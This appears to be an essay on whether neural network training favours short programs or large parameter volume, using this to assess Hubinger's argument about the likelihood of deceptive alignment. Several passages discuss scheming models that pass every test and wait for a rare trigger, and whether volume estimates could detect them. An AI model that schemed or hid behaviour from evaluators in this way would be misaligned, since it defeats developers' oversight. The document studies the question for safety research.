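A few lines of algebra show where each optimizer ends up in a regression with two weights. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of weights, so researchers have compared training with a much cruder procedure. They choose all the weights at random, keep the network if it fits the training data, and otherwise try again. Each attempt starts afresh, so earlier attempts don't affect the result. The chance of producing a given function that fits the data is proportional to its parameter volume, the share of weight settings that implement it.

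If SGD produces functions at about the same rates as randomly sampling weights does, the path it takes through weight space seems to matter little. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger uses such a comparison as evidence for low path dependence, and concludes that the inductive bias comes mostly from the random distribution of the weights and how weights map to functions.

### Comparing SGD with random guessing

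The comparison comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* For each function f that fits a training set S, they estimated two probabilities. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD ends in f when it starts from random weights. P_B(f | S) is the probability that randomly drawn weights implement f, given that they fit S. The B stands for "Bayesian", because Bayes's rule gives the same answer to somebody who starts with the initialization distribution as a prior and rules out every function that makes a mistake on S:

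P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the parameter volume of f and P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit.

To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data and counted how often each function appeared. They usually stopped each run once the network classified every training example correctly. Guessing parameters at random until a network fits thousands of training images is infeasible, so they estimated P_B with Gaussian processes, statistical models that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide.

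They counted two networks as implementing the same function if both gave the same labels to a fixed test set, usually of 100 images, because two networks will almost never agree on every possible image.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 examples. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label the 100 test images, so the average function has a probability of about 10^-30. Yet the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. For each of these functions, the probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

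Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a sequence-processing network on film reviews and a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. The agreement also held approximately when they replaced SGD with Adam or one of three other adaptive optimizers.

They attribute the agreement to the volumes of the fitting functions, which differ by many orders of magnitude. A function with an enormous volume probably also has a large basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which SGD reaches it, and the other influences on SGD are too weak to cancel such differences. If so, the agreement should weaken when the volumes are more even, and it did when they randomized 20% of the training labels, which evens them out. The average test error was then 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for random sampling.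 The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training.

### Averages over many runs

P_SGD averages over random starting weights and data orders. Even if P_SGD matched P_B perfectly, the starting weights could still completely determine the result of each run. Low path dependence, in the sense that a run's early history doesn't help predict its outcome, is a claim about individual runs, and the experiment did not test it.

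The results do limit how much the runs can differ on ordinary test images. With only two possible labels, two networks can disagree on an image only if one of them is wrong, so with an average error of 1.88%, two SGD runs disagree on fewer than four of the 100 images on average.

But these images came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment could not have detected the kind of difference that Vasudeva and colleagues found between SGD and Adam when they swapped the coloured patches in their test images. SGD and Adam could match random sampling equally well on ordinary images and still produce networks that follow different rules on other kinds of images.

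The factor of ten is tiny compared with a range of 30 orders of magnitude, and Mingard and colleagues reasonably describe the deviations as second-order effects. But it is about 3.3 bits, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two functions with similar volumes. Second-order effects can also matter in practice. When the researchers increased Adam's batch size from 32 to 128, the average test error rose from 1.13% to 2.20%.

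### Finding networks without gradients

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested a method called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. They used tasks small enough to make this feasible. They reported that these networks generalized about as well as networks trained with SGD when the two had a similar loss after adjusting for the size of the weights. They concluded that good generalization comes mainly from the architecture, and that SGD's bias is secondary.

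Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on only 16 images to tell handwritten zeros from sevens. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce very large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero when the network first gets all the labels right. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD practically stops.

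With these starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guessing reached 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive number doesn't change the label it gives any input.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks they had found by guessing. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The functions that SGD tends to find must therefore occupy only a small part of the parameter volume of networks that fit the training data.

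Making the networks larger helped separate the optimizer's influence from the architecture's. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but guessing did about equally well at every width, so the improvement must come from SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse under guessing, and either worse or the same with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

The amount of data may explain part of the conflict with the earlier results. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Peleg and Hein could guess networks for at most 32 images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Random labeling gets 16 two-class images all right about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion. Mingard and colleagues used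 an approximation instead of sampling large networks directly, and Peleg and Hein object that this approximation requires infinite width. So there is no direct comparison with both realistic networks and plenty of data.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some mismatch. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* points out that SGD follows the immediate gradient. A function can have a very large volume without lying in the direction that lowers the loss fastest at the start of training.

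### Estimating the volume of trained networks

Guessing will never find a language model, but it is possible to estimate how unlikely such a find would be. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and change its weights in many random directions. In each direction, they measure how far they can go before the network's outputs differ noticeably from the original ones. These distances give an estimate of the local volume, the probability that random weights would land in the surrounding region of similar behaviour. (A related measure, the learning coefficient, describes how fast a volume of this kind shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter.)

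For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

The negative logarithm of this probability is about 1.2 billion bits. Scherlis and Belrose interpret such numbers as description lengths. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the network to a receiver who knows the architecture and the initialization distribution. The sender can transmit any network in the region, so a larger region requires fewer bits, and doubling the volume saves one bit.

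This description length differs from K(f), the length of the shortest program of any kind that computes f. Storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes about a billion bits, so a plain list of Pythia's weights is shorter than the description that the estimated volume implies. The method tends to underestimate volumes, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth. But the discrepancy is a good reason not to treat a measured volume as a measurement of K.

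Their comparison of two image classifiers is more informative because it depends only on which volume is larger. They trained one network normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still did well on its training data but generalized worse. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but fell below it after about 30,000 steps. The difference was measurable even on training images where the two networks behaved alike.

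Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. The experiment supports the idea that volume can distinguish networks that behave identically on the available data. It doesn't show whether a schemer would have a larger or smaller volume than an aligned model, because the poisoned network failed on ordinary images, which a schemer would handle well.

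They also think that the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, that training samples networks exactly as Bayes's rule would, is probably false for real networks. In a simple model of the loss, training concentrates the weights much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so the distribution within a low-loss region doesn't match the Bayesian one. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending up in a region, taken as a whole, is proportional to the region's volume. They suggest that adaptive optimizers such as Adam partly cancel the advantage that the architecture gives to simple functions. This would fit the earlier finding that SGD favors simple rules more strongly than Adam does.

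### Why random networks generalize at all

The success of guessing is surprising because a large network can also fit the training data in many ways that generalize badly. Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data will generalize if a much smaller network could explain the data. They study networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged.

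Suppose that a network w neurons wide and d layers deep reproduces the true function almost exactly. A larger network, W neurons wide and D layers deep, can contain a copy of the small one, and there are a great many ways to set its weights so that the copy still works. One small network therefore accounts for a very large volume of large networks, far more than the badly generalizing ones occupy once there is enough data. With n training examples, the share of new inputs on which a random fitting network makes an error is, with high probability, at most about

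w·d·W·D / n,

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. A smaller explanation gives a better guarantee. So does a stable one, whose outputs hardly change when its weights change slightly.

This result supports a simplicity bias that doesn't come from the optimizer. But a function is "simple" here if a small, stable network can compute it, which isn't always the same as having a short program. A short program can repeat one step a thousand times in a loop, but the networks Madhow and Wang study have no loops, so they may need separate layers, with their own weights, for each repetition.

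### A function with a longer code and a larger volume

*A brief note on simplicity bias* distinguishes the claim that SGD matches random sampling from the claim that networks trained on real data tend to find simple functions. To infer the second from the first, a defender of the simplicity prior has to show that functions with large parameter volume tend to have short descriptions.

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose that 20 bits specify all the parameters of a model, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible settings. The model computes function A whenever the first eight bits match a certain pattern, and function B whenever the first ten bits match any one of 16 other patterns. No two of these 16 patterns share their first nine bits, so they can't be merged into a shorter pattern. Suppose also that A and B are the only functions that fit the training data.

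| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of its shortest code | 8 bits | 10 bits |
| Number of settings | 2^12 = 4,096 | 16 × 2^10 = 16,384 |
| Probability if only the shortest code counts | 80% | 20% |
| Probability under random sampling | 20% | 80% |

B's shortest code is longer than A's, but B has four times the volume because it has 16 codes, each with a quarter of the weight of A's code. A training process that selected functions by volume would usually produce B, even though the course of training had no influence on the result.

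Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest member of each class would give the wrong answer here, because B's advantage comes from the number of its codes.

### The reply from the coding theorem

Defenders can reply with the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. It states that a universal machine, one that can run any program, outputs x with probability 2^-K(x) when fed random bits, up to a constant factor that is the same for every x.

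In the first half of the proof, the random bits begin with the shortest program for x with probability 2^-K(x), so x is at least that likely. The second half covers the case where x is likely because many long programs produce it. A short program can then approximate the probabilities of all outputs and assign short codewords to the likely ones, which gives x a short description. On a universal machine, B's many codes would therefore guarantee that B also has a code of about six bits, plus a constant. The defender can say that the example works only because the model is too limited to use that code.

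This is a good reply when the differences are large, but the constant matters when they are small. In the example, the volumes correspond to 8 bits for A and 6 bits for B, while the shortest codes have 8 and 10 bits. The largest discrepancy is four bits, so a constant of four bits would make the example consistent with the theorem. The constant has to cover the program that decodes the codewords, which can be much longer than four bits. The constant might not matter if an aligned model needed 10,000 more bits than a deceptive one, but if it needed only ten more, we could not use the theorem to tell which had the larger volume. Hubinger does not say which figure is closer to the truth.

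A neural network of fixed size is also not a universal machine, and the theorem does not carry over in full. For a wide range of ordinary input–output maps, Kamaludin Dingle and co-authors derived a weaker result, which Mingard and colleagues apply to the map from weights to functions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·C(f) + b).

Here C(f) is a computable estimate of description length, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The result is only an upper bound, so it implies that complicated functions are rare but not that simple functions are common. As Mingard and colleagues note, the bound would hold even if every function were equally likely.

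Dingle and co-authors also showed that most of the probability lies fairly close to the bound, so a function drawn at random will usually be about as likely as its complexity suggests. But this does not help much to compare two particular functions chosen for other reasons, such as an aligned model and a schemer, because some simple outputs are far rarer than the bound allows, and either model could be one of them.

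Parity, the function that reports whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd, is a plausible example. Its program is a single line, but changing any one bit changes the answer. Mingard and colleagues describe a result by De Palma and co-authors that random ReLU networks usually compute functions much less sensitive to such changes than a random function is. Parity should therefore be much rarer among random networks than you would expect from its short program.

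How researchers measure complexity matters for the same reason. In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues found that functions with a high probability also had a low critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs whose label changes after some small perturbation. This is direct evidence of a preference for insensitive functions. They add that other approximations to description length showed similar correlations in earlier work, so insensitivity and short description length often go together, though not in the case of parity.

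### Activation functions and the scale of the weights

The details of the network also affect which functions have a large volume. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, 2025) notes that research on untrained networks can explain the simplicity bias through architecture alone, and that ReLU neurons seem critical to it in typical architectures. This research includes *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024), which found that networks with random weights compute very simple functions.

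For some types of neuron, the simplicity bias depends on the scale of the weights. A tanh neuron smoothly compresses its input into the range from −1 to 1. In a deep tanh network with small random weights, similar inputs remain similar from layer to layer. If the variance of the weights exceeds a certain threshold, each layer amplifies small differences, and similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. In this "chaotic regime", which ReLU networks don't have, random functions become closer to arbitrary as the network gets deeper, and the simplicity bias fades.

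In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this transition to vary the bias. Their networks learned Boolean functions, which take binary inputs and return a yes or a no. They combined the probability that a random network computes a function of a given complexity with an estimate of how well functions of that complexity fit the data. This accurately predicted what networks learned when trained with SGD.

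Random sampling favors simple functions only if the bias toward them is strong, because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. If each extra bit of description doubles the number of functions, the probability of each function must fall by at least half per bit, or complex functions will dominate because there are so many more of them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues conclude that deep networks succeed because their bias is strong enough to offset this growth and because real data have structure.

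Developers rarely use weight variances in the chaotic regime, so these results don't cast doubt on the simplicity bias of ordinary networks. But they do show that the bias depends on the training recipe. Two recipes that differ only in the variance of the initial weights could both have low path dependence, and only one might favour simple functions.

### Hubinger's argument from generalization

Hubinger also makes an independent argument, without mentioning volume, that networks generalize well because both their bias and real-world data favour simplicity. To support it, Hubinger considers a bias towards speed. In one experiment, researchers trained language models of different sizes on a translation task, and the models only just large enough to fit the training data had the worst test results. A strong speed bias would select roughly these models, since they do the least computation, so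 Hubinger concludes that real-world data favour simplicity rather than speed. Hubinger adds that almost every other prior people propose favours something like a lookup table, which stores the training examples and cannot handle new ones.

Other research supports both halves of the argument. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows that real datasets have low description length, and that GPT-3 assigns higher probability to sequences generated by short formulas. Even language models with random weights had a simplicity bias, which helps defend the argument because these models have no training history. But Teney adds that simplicity is a good prior only on average, so a different prior may work better for a particular task.

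The bias is also very strong in the respects researchers can measure. Only about one in 10^25 of the possible labellings of 100 test images contains three errors or fewer. The SGD networks in the digit experiment made fewer than two errors on average, so at least half of them must have made three or fewer. The bias towards functions with few errors therefore amounts to about 83 bits.

### Models that agree on every test

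None of those 83 bits distinguishes between two functions that give the same label to every test image. Suppose A and B from the 20-bit example agree on all the training and test data and differ only on untried inputs. Now add a function C that fits the training data but fails the test. Four 14-bit patterns produce C, so it has 256 settings.

| | Shortest code only | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
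| Chance of passing the test (A or B) | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Chance of A | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Chance of B | 19.8% | 79.0% |

Under either bias, the model would be expected to pass the test in 80 of 81 runs, so a developer could not tell from the test results which bias was at work, however many runs they carried out. But one bias would produce A about four times out of five, and the other would produce B just as often. Good generalization is strong evidence against a bias that favours C, but it does not help distinguish A from B.

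A defender can answer that a bias operating through the weights cannot depend on which behaviour is tested, so it would be strange if a network's simplicity bias applied to images of digits but not to goals. This is a reasonable argument for expecting the same bias throughout the network. But random sampling in the example also works the same way throughout the model, and it still favours B. The defender also needs the bias to favour short descriptions, and success on test data is equally compatible with a bias towards large volume.

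The theorem by Madhow and Wang has a similar limit, because its guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. They also prove that a random network can fit some deliberately corrupted labels and still be right about most new inputs. Their proof uses a network that follows the true function everywhere except in narrow spikes around the corrupted examples. A real network need not work like this, but the construction shows that excellent test results are compatible with very different behaviour on a few inputs, as with a schemer that waits for a rare signal.

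Volume estimates like those of Scherlis and Belrose could in principle show which kind of model takes up more of the weight space, even though developers may never find a test input that exposes a schemer. Researchers could then compare models by volume instead of code length, which would be closer to comparing them by what training selects for. A schemer could have the smaller volume even if its goal is very short.

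## Programs with reading errors: equal length, unequal probability

Sampling weights at random and keeping those that fit is a crude form of Bayesian learning. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a distribution over weights and shifts probability towards the weights that predict the data well. It follows no path through weight space, and the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. It favours solutions that take up a large volume of weight space, and being short is only one way for a program to do that. Low path dependence therefore doesn't by itself bring a preference for short programs, even in this case, where such a preference should be easiest to find.

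### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, describes how the preferences of an ideal Bayesian learner change as it sees more data. It measures a solution's complexity by the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with similar loss shrinks as the allowed increase in loss, t, gets smaller. For small t, this volume is roughly proportional to t^λ.

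Suppose moving a single weight by w raises the loss by w². The weight can then move by at most √t, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by only w⁴, the weight can move by t^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A solution with d weights that each affect the loss quadratically and independently has λ = d/2, the highest possible value.

In a "regular" model every solution has λ = d/2, so λ does not distinguish between them. Neural networks are not regular. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), the mathematician Murfet explains that multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number, and dividing the weights out of it by the same number, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. He considers this symmetry a technicality on its own. Singular learning theory is useful because solutions can also differ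 in how many other changes they tolerate, and therefore in λ.

With n examples, the data can barely detect a difference in average loss smaller than about 1/n. The volume that counts is therefore the volume at a tolerance of 1/n, which is roughly n^−λ. The data also reduce the probability of a solution with average loss L by a factor of e^(−nL). Multiplying the two factors and taking minus the natural logarithm gives the free energy,

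F ≈ n·L + λ·log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable, and a gap of one unit corresponds to odds of e to 1. Suppose solution A has no excess loss and λ = 50, while solution B has excess loss of 0.01 per example and λ = 10.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 79 | B |
| 10,000 | 461 | 192 | B |
| 42,600 | 533 | 533 | neither |
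| 100,000 | 576 | 1,115 | A |

With 1,000 examples, the learner's odds favor the imperfect solution B over A by more than 10^115 to 1. The odds shift to A at about 42,600 examples, and a thousand examples later they favor A by several thousand to one. Having favored B earlier doesn't affect the final odds, which would be the same for a learner that received all 100,000 examples at once.

Murfet and Troiani (2025) point out in *Programs as Singularities* that a wrong program can beat a correct one in this way when data are limited. They also warn that the formula omits smaller terms, which they expect to matter when the solutions are programs.

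An error-tolerant learner with a simplicity prior would also switch from a short, imperfect program to a longer, accurate one, but it would give each program a fixed penalty based on its length. Here the penalty is λ·log n, which grows with the amount of data, and a longer program need not have a larger λ.

### A machine that misreads its own program

In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) gives an example in which a program's length does not determine its λ. The example uses a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The program is a string of symbols on a "description tape", which the machine reads repeatedly as it runs. Murfet adds a small chance of error to each reading, so the machine may misread a symbol once and read it correctly the next time.

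The error rates turn a discrete set of programs into a continuous space. A program without errors is one point in this space, and nearby points are the same program with small error rates. The learner has to infer from inputs and outputs which point produced them. A program gets more probability if predictions stay good in a larger volume around it, as with a network's weights.

The machine misreads a given symbol with a small probability ε. If one misreading can spoil the output, the chance of a wrong output is roughly proportional to ε. Murfet assumes that the observed outputs already contain a little noise, in which case the loss grows with the square of that chance. So the loss is proportional to ε², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ, the same as an ordinary weight.

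Suppose the program gives the right output even if the machine misreads this symbol up to k times. A wrong output then requires at least k + 1 misreadings, which has a probability of about ε^(k+1). The loss is at most proportional to ε^(2(k+1)), and the symbol adds at most 1/(2(k+1)).

In the 2024 post, Murfet derived a weaker limit, 1/(k+2), by showing that every term in the expansion of the loss vanishes up to the power k + 1, so the lowest possible power is k + 2. But each term is a product of two factors, and both vanish until there are k + 1 errors, so the lowest power is 2(k+1). Murfet and Troiani use this to get the stronger limit.

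| Misreadings with no effect on the output (k) | Limit in the 2024 post | Limit in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Small differences per symbol can add up to a large difference in probability. Take two programs, P and Q, that consist of 100 binary symbols each and give the same outputs. A prior based on code length would give them equal probability. In P every symbol matters independently and a single misreading can be fatal, so λ is 50. In Q the same is true of 80 symbols, but the program tolerates any single misreading among the other 20. These 20 add at most 1/4 each, so λ is at most 45. With 10,000 examples, Q gets roughly 10,000^5, or 10^20, times as much probability as P, if we ignore the smaller terms.

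Even if Q were four unprotected symbols longer than P, its λ would be at most 47. The learner would still favor Q by about 10^12 to 1, although a simplicity prior would favor P by 16 to 1.

Shorter programs still tend to have a lower λ, because each symbol a program uses can add as much as 1/2 to λ, while unused symbols add nothing. Murfet concludes that simplicity, as measured by λ, includes robustness to errors as well as brevity.

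Programs can gain this robustness quite easily, for example by running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote, but this makes them slower. Hubinger treats speed as a separate bias that works against deception, but in Murfet's example a slower program can gain probability because repeating the calculation makes it more robust.

### A worked example, and its limits

Murfet and Troiani calculate the effect for a very small program that accepts any string of As and Bs containing at least one A. They run it for two steps on six strings of one or two letters. The machine can misread the program's code in 30 ways, and 24 of these never change the answer if they happen only once.

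Some of the 24 errors are harmless because they affect instructions that the program doesn't need. Others do damage only in pairs. For example, on the input A, the machine may mistakenly write a B over the A. This alone doesn't matter, since the program has already accepted the string. But if the machine then misreads the instruction for what to do on seeing a B, it rejects the string.

If only these 24 errors can occur, λ is at most 6, half the general limit of 12. With all 30 errors allowed, Murfet and Troiani found that the loss curved upwards in only four of 30 independent directions. The number of symbols in the code is a very poor guide to how many of them the learner is penalised for.

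The theorem behind the limit of 6 requires that the program answer yes or no after a fixed number of steps, that the set of inputs be finite, and that at least one program give all the right answers. It also requires specifying which errors are possible. If the machine can misread anything, an error in the last step can change the answer when there is no time left to correct it, so the theorem gives no improved limit for the full space of errors. A majority vote has a similar weakness, because the machine could misread the instructions for counting the votes.

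The learning coefficient λ depends on the universal machine and on how researchers model its errors, much as description length depends on the programming language. The same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low one in another.

Murfet does not present the example as a result about neural networks. *Simple versus Short* calls the relation between Bayesian learning and network training "not understood at present". Nobody knows whether training favours programs that correct their own errors. Murfet suggests that "backup heads" in transformers, components that take over when another component fails, might be a sign that it does.

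SGD may favour low λ because it has difficulty leaving regions where λ is low. In these regions, there are many directions in which changing the weights barely changes the network's behaviour, so the gradient in those directions is close to zero. But a run that settles wherever it first gets stuck ends up in a place that depends on its path. If this is how SGD comes to favour low λ, the preference could exist alongside high path dependence, and evidence for one would not be evidence against the other.

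### Description lengths based on volume

When Murfet wrote the 2024 post, the standard theory linking Bayesian learning to description length covered only regular models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extended that theory to singular models.

As in Scherlis and Belrose's example, a sender and a receiver both know the network's architecture, but here the sender wants to transmit a dataset. The sender first transmits a description of a trained network, then uses the network's predictions to compress the data. A more precise description of the network is longer but lets the sender compress the data further. The best compromise is to describe the network to a tolerance of about 1/n.

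Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a code of this kind whose total length exceeds the ideal by

λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded remainder.

The ideal is the length the sender could achieve if they knew the true source of the data. The number m describes the shape of the low-loss region in more detail and has only a small effect. With 10,000 examples and a λ of 50, the first term is about 660 bits. For a regular model with 1,000 weights, λ is 500 and the same term is about 6,600 bits.

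The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, that some setting of the weights reproduces this source exactly, and that the model never assigns a probability below a fixed minimum. It shows that the remainder is bounded but doesn't give a value for the bound. For two solutions that differ by 10 in λ, the first term differs by about 130 bits at 10,000 examples, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the remainder is smaller.

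The result firmly links λ to a description length. But this length again measures volume, whereas Hubinger's comparison of goals requires the length of the shortest program.

Urdshals and colleagues also tested the theory on real language models. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many stages of training, and rounded the weights to a limited number of values. For each model they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. The theory predicts that a model with a higher λ needs finer rounding, because its weights can change less before the loss rises by a given amount.

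Models with a higher estimated λ did need finer rounding. Over a large part of training, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation. Both quantities rose during training, so some correlation would be expected anyway, but such a close fit is good evidence that the estimates measure something real. The estimates are sensitive to the estimation method's settings, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer to compare them with. A behaviour that appears on one input in a million would also hardly affect an average loss with a tolerance of 0.5, so this kind of test could not distinguish a schemer from an aligned model.

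### Can a network's weights act like a list of programs?

Lucius Bushnaq has tried to connect volume to the length of actual programs. He starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning that considers every possible program and gives short ones more weight.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, first shows that simple functions get extra weight even when all programs start out equally likely, for the same reason as in the first half of the coding theorem's proof. If all programs have exactly 1,000 bits, a function that needs only 100 bits leaves the other 900 free, so its probability is at least 2^−100.

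This is the strongest reason to expect volume and description length to agree. In a neural network, the weights that a solution leaves free would correspond to the 900 spare bits.

Bushnaq then proves a limit on the errors of a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over a network's weights. Choose any weight setting w and any tolerance t. Over n examples, the learner's total expected error, in bits, is at most

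(the total error of w) + n·t + C(w, t).

Here C(w, t) is the number of bits needed to pick out, from all possible weight settings, those that agree with w to within t on every input. For example, if those settings occupy one part in 2^1,000 of the available volume, C is 1,000 bits.

Unlike the standard theorems of singular learning theory, this one doesn't require the examples to be independent draws from one source, so it also holds when conditions change between training and use. But the weight settings must agree with w on all inputs that might occur, rather than on average over the training data. Fewer settings meet this stricter condition, so C is usually higher.

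The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors happen. If C is 1,000 bits, the learner could predict perfectly throughout training and make all its errors after conditions change. Giving the correct answer a probability of one in a million adds only about 20 bits to the total, so the limit allows many confident mistakes. The theorem also concerns a learner that averages over all weight settings and keeps updating, whereas developers usually deploy a single network.

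The theorem is still stated in terms of volume, so to bring in program length Bushnaq would also have to show that any short program has a correspondingly large volume in the network's weight space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. For example, a family of polynomials with adjustable coefficients would count as a "network" under the definition, and there is no reason to expect it to favour short programs.

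The claim might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal computer, such as recurrent networks, or transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back. Bushnaq first expected this ability to be enough, but has not been able to prove it. The difficulty is that the spare weights must not interfere with the program, whatever values they take. In a program with 900 spare bits this is automatic, but a network's spare weights can still send signals to the neurons that run the program.

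An earlier sketch by Bushnaq, *Proof idea* (2025), gives an impression of how large the constants could be. In a comment on it, Bushnaq described a construction in which a transformer stores a program in its weights and runs it. The resulting limit on the error contains the program's length multiplied by

f·(9/2 + 5d/2),

where f is the number of bits per weight and d is the width of the network's main internal channel. With 16-bit weights and a width of 1,000, each bit of program adds about 40,000 bits to the limit. Bushnaq called the construction very inefficient and hoped to reduce the factor in brackets to 1, but had no proof. The sketch is only a rough guide, because Bushnaq has since replaced it and says that the original post contains many mistakes.

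A factor like this weakens the simplicity argument more than the constant in the coding theorem does, because it applies to every bit. The construction therefore could not show that a 1,000-bit program has a larger volume than a 2,000-bit one. It guarantees the shorter program a share of at least about 2^−40,000,000, but the longer program's share might be far above its own guaranteed minimum.

Murfet raised a more basic objection in the comments. In Solomonoff induction, description length adds a fixed amount to the error. A prior based on description length does the same in a continuous model, but the error there also includes a λ log n term, which eventually outweighs the fixed amount as n grows. Murfet saw no reason to focus on the smaller term. Bushnaq replied that description length can affect λ, since a short program leaves more weights free.

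They ended up largely in agreement. If a network can run a program, the program's length sets a ceiling on λ, after allowing for the overhead of the simulation. But λ can be well below the ceiling, because the network may have a more natural way to compute the same function, or one that tolerates more errors. Bushnaq accepted that describing λ as "sort of" description length had been misleading. If one program has a ceiling of 100 and another a ceiling of 110, the second can still have the lower λ.

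### How much data the theory needs

All the results about λ in this theory describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that real networks never come close to that limit, using a network simple enough to analyse.

The network has one input, 128 hidden neurons and 256 weights, and its task is to output zero for every input. It does so whenever the 128 output weights are zero, whatever the values of the 128 input weights. The theory therefore gives λ = 128/2 = 64.

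To see when this value becomes relevant, the post breaks the network's output into a series of increasingly wiggly curves. The curves' contributions to the loss shrink extremely fast along the series. With n examples, the learner can detect only contributions larger than about 1/n, so only the first few curves matter. The network has 256 weights, but with any realistic amount of data it behaves as though it had far fewer.

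The measured value of λ is then much lower than 64, and it keeps rising as data are added. In a sampling experiment, it grew roughly with the square of log n, as a rough calculation in the post had predicted. Reaching the true value would take more data than the visible universe could hold. According to the post, the gap between the measured and true values is probably wider in larger and less tidy networks.

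This undermines assigning each solution a single, fixed λ, as the free-energy table above does, but not the idea behind it. The post accepts that the volume of the low-loss region controls how well a Bayesian learner generalizes, and that the usual estimates of λ measure this volume at a given amount of data. The compression experiments with Pythia used such estimates, so their results remain valid, although they may reveal little about λ in the strict sense.

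Murfet's noisy programs can show the same effect. Suppose one misreading of a certain symbol spoils the output on one input in a million, while on all other inputs it takes two. If the symbol is misread with probability ε, the loss is about 10^−6·ε² + ε⁴. With unlimited data the ε² term dominates, and the symbol adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, as if it had no protection. But the two terms are equal only when the loss is around 10^−12. Until the learner has seen about a trillion examples, the symbol effectively adds about 1/4, and the learner would treat the program almost exactly like one that tolerates a single misreading on every input.

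## Modular addition: what repeated convergence shows

Besides the comparison of SGD with random sampling, Hubinger offers grokking as evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a small network memorizes part of an arithmetic table and then, much later, learns to fill in the rest correctly. Hubinger calls this outcome "overdetermined" in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, because the network ends up with the exact algorithm whatever happened earlier in the run. Arithmetic is a good test of this claim because researchers can work out from the weights how the network gets its answers, then compare different runs.

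### From memorized entries to the whole table

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1, the remainder when 13 is divided by 12. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables for this and similar operations. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could not use its digits or size.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97. The full table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but barely generalized before about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the other half right. There are about 10^9,250 ways to fill in the missing half and only one is correct, so the training process must have a very strong bias towards the true rule.

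The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. Power and colleagues found that for one operation, combining permutations of five objects, each percentage point of data removed near the lower limit added 40–50% to the typical training time.

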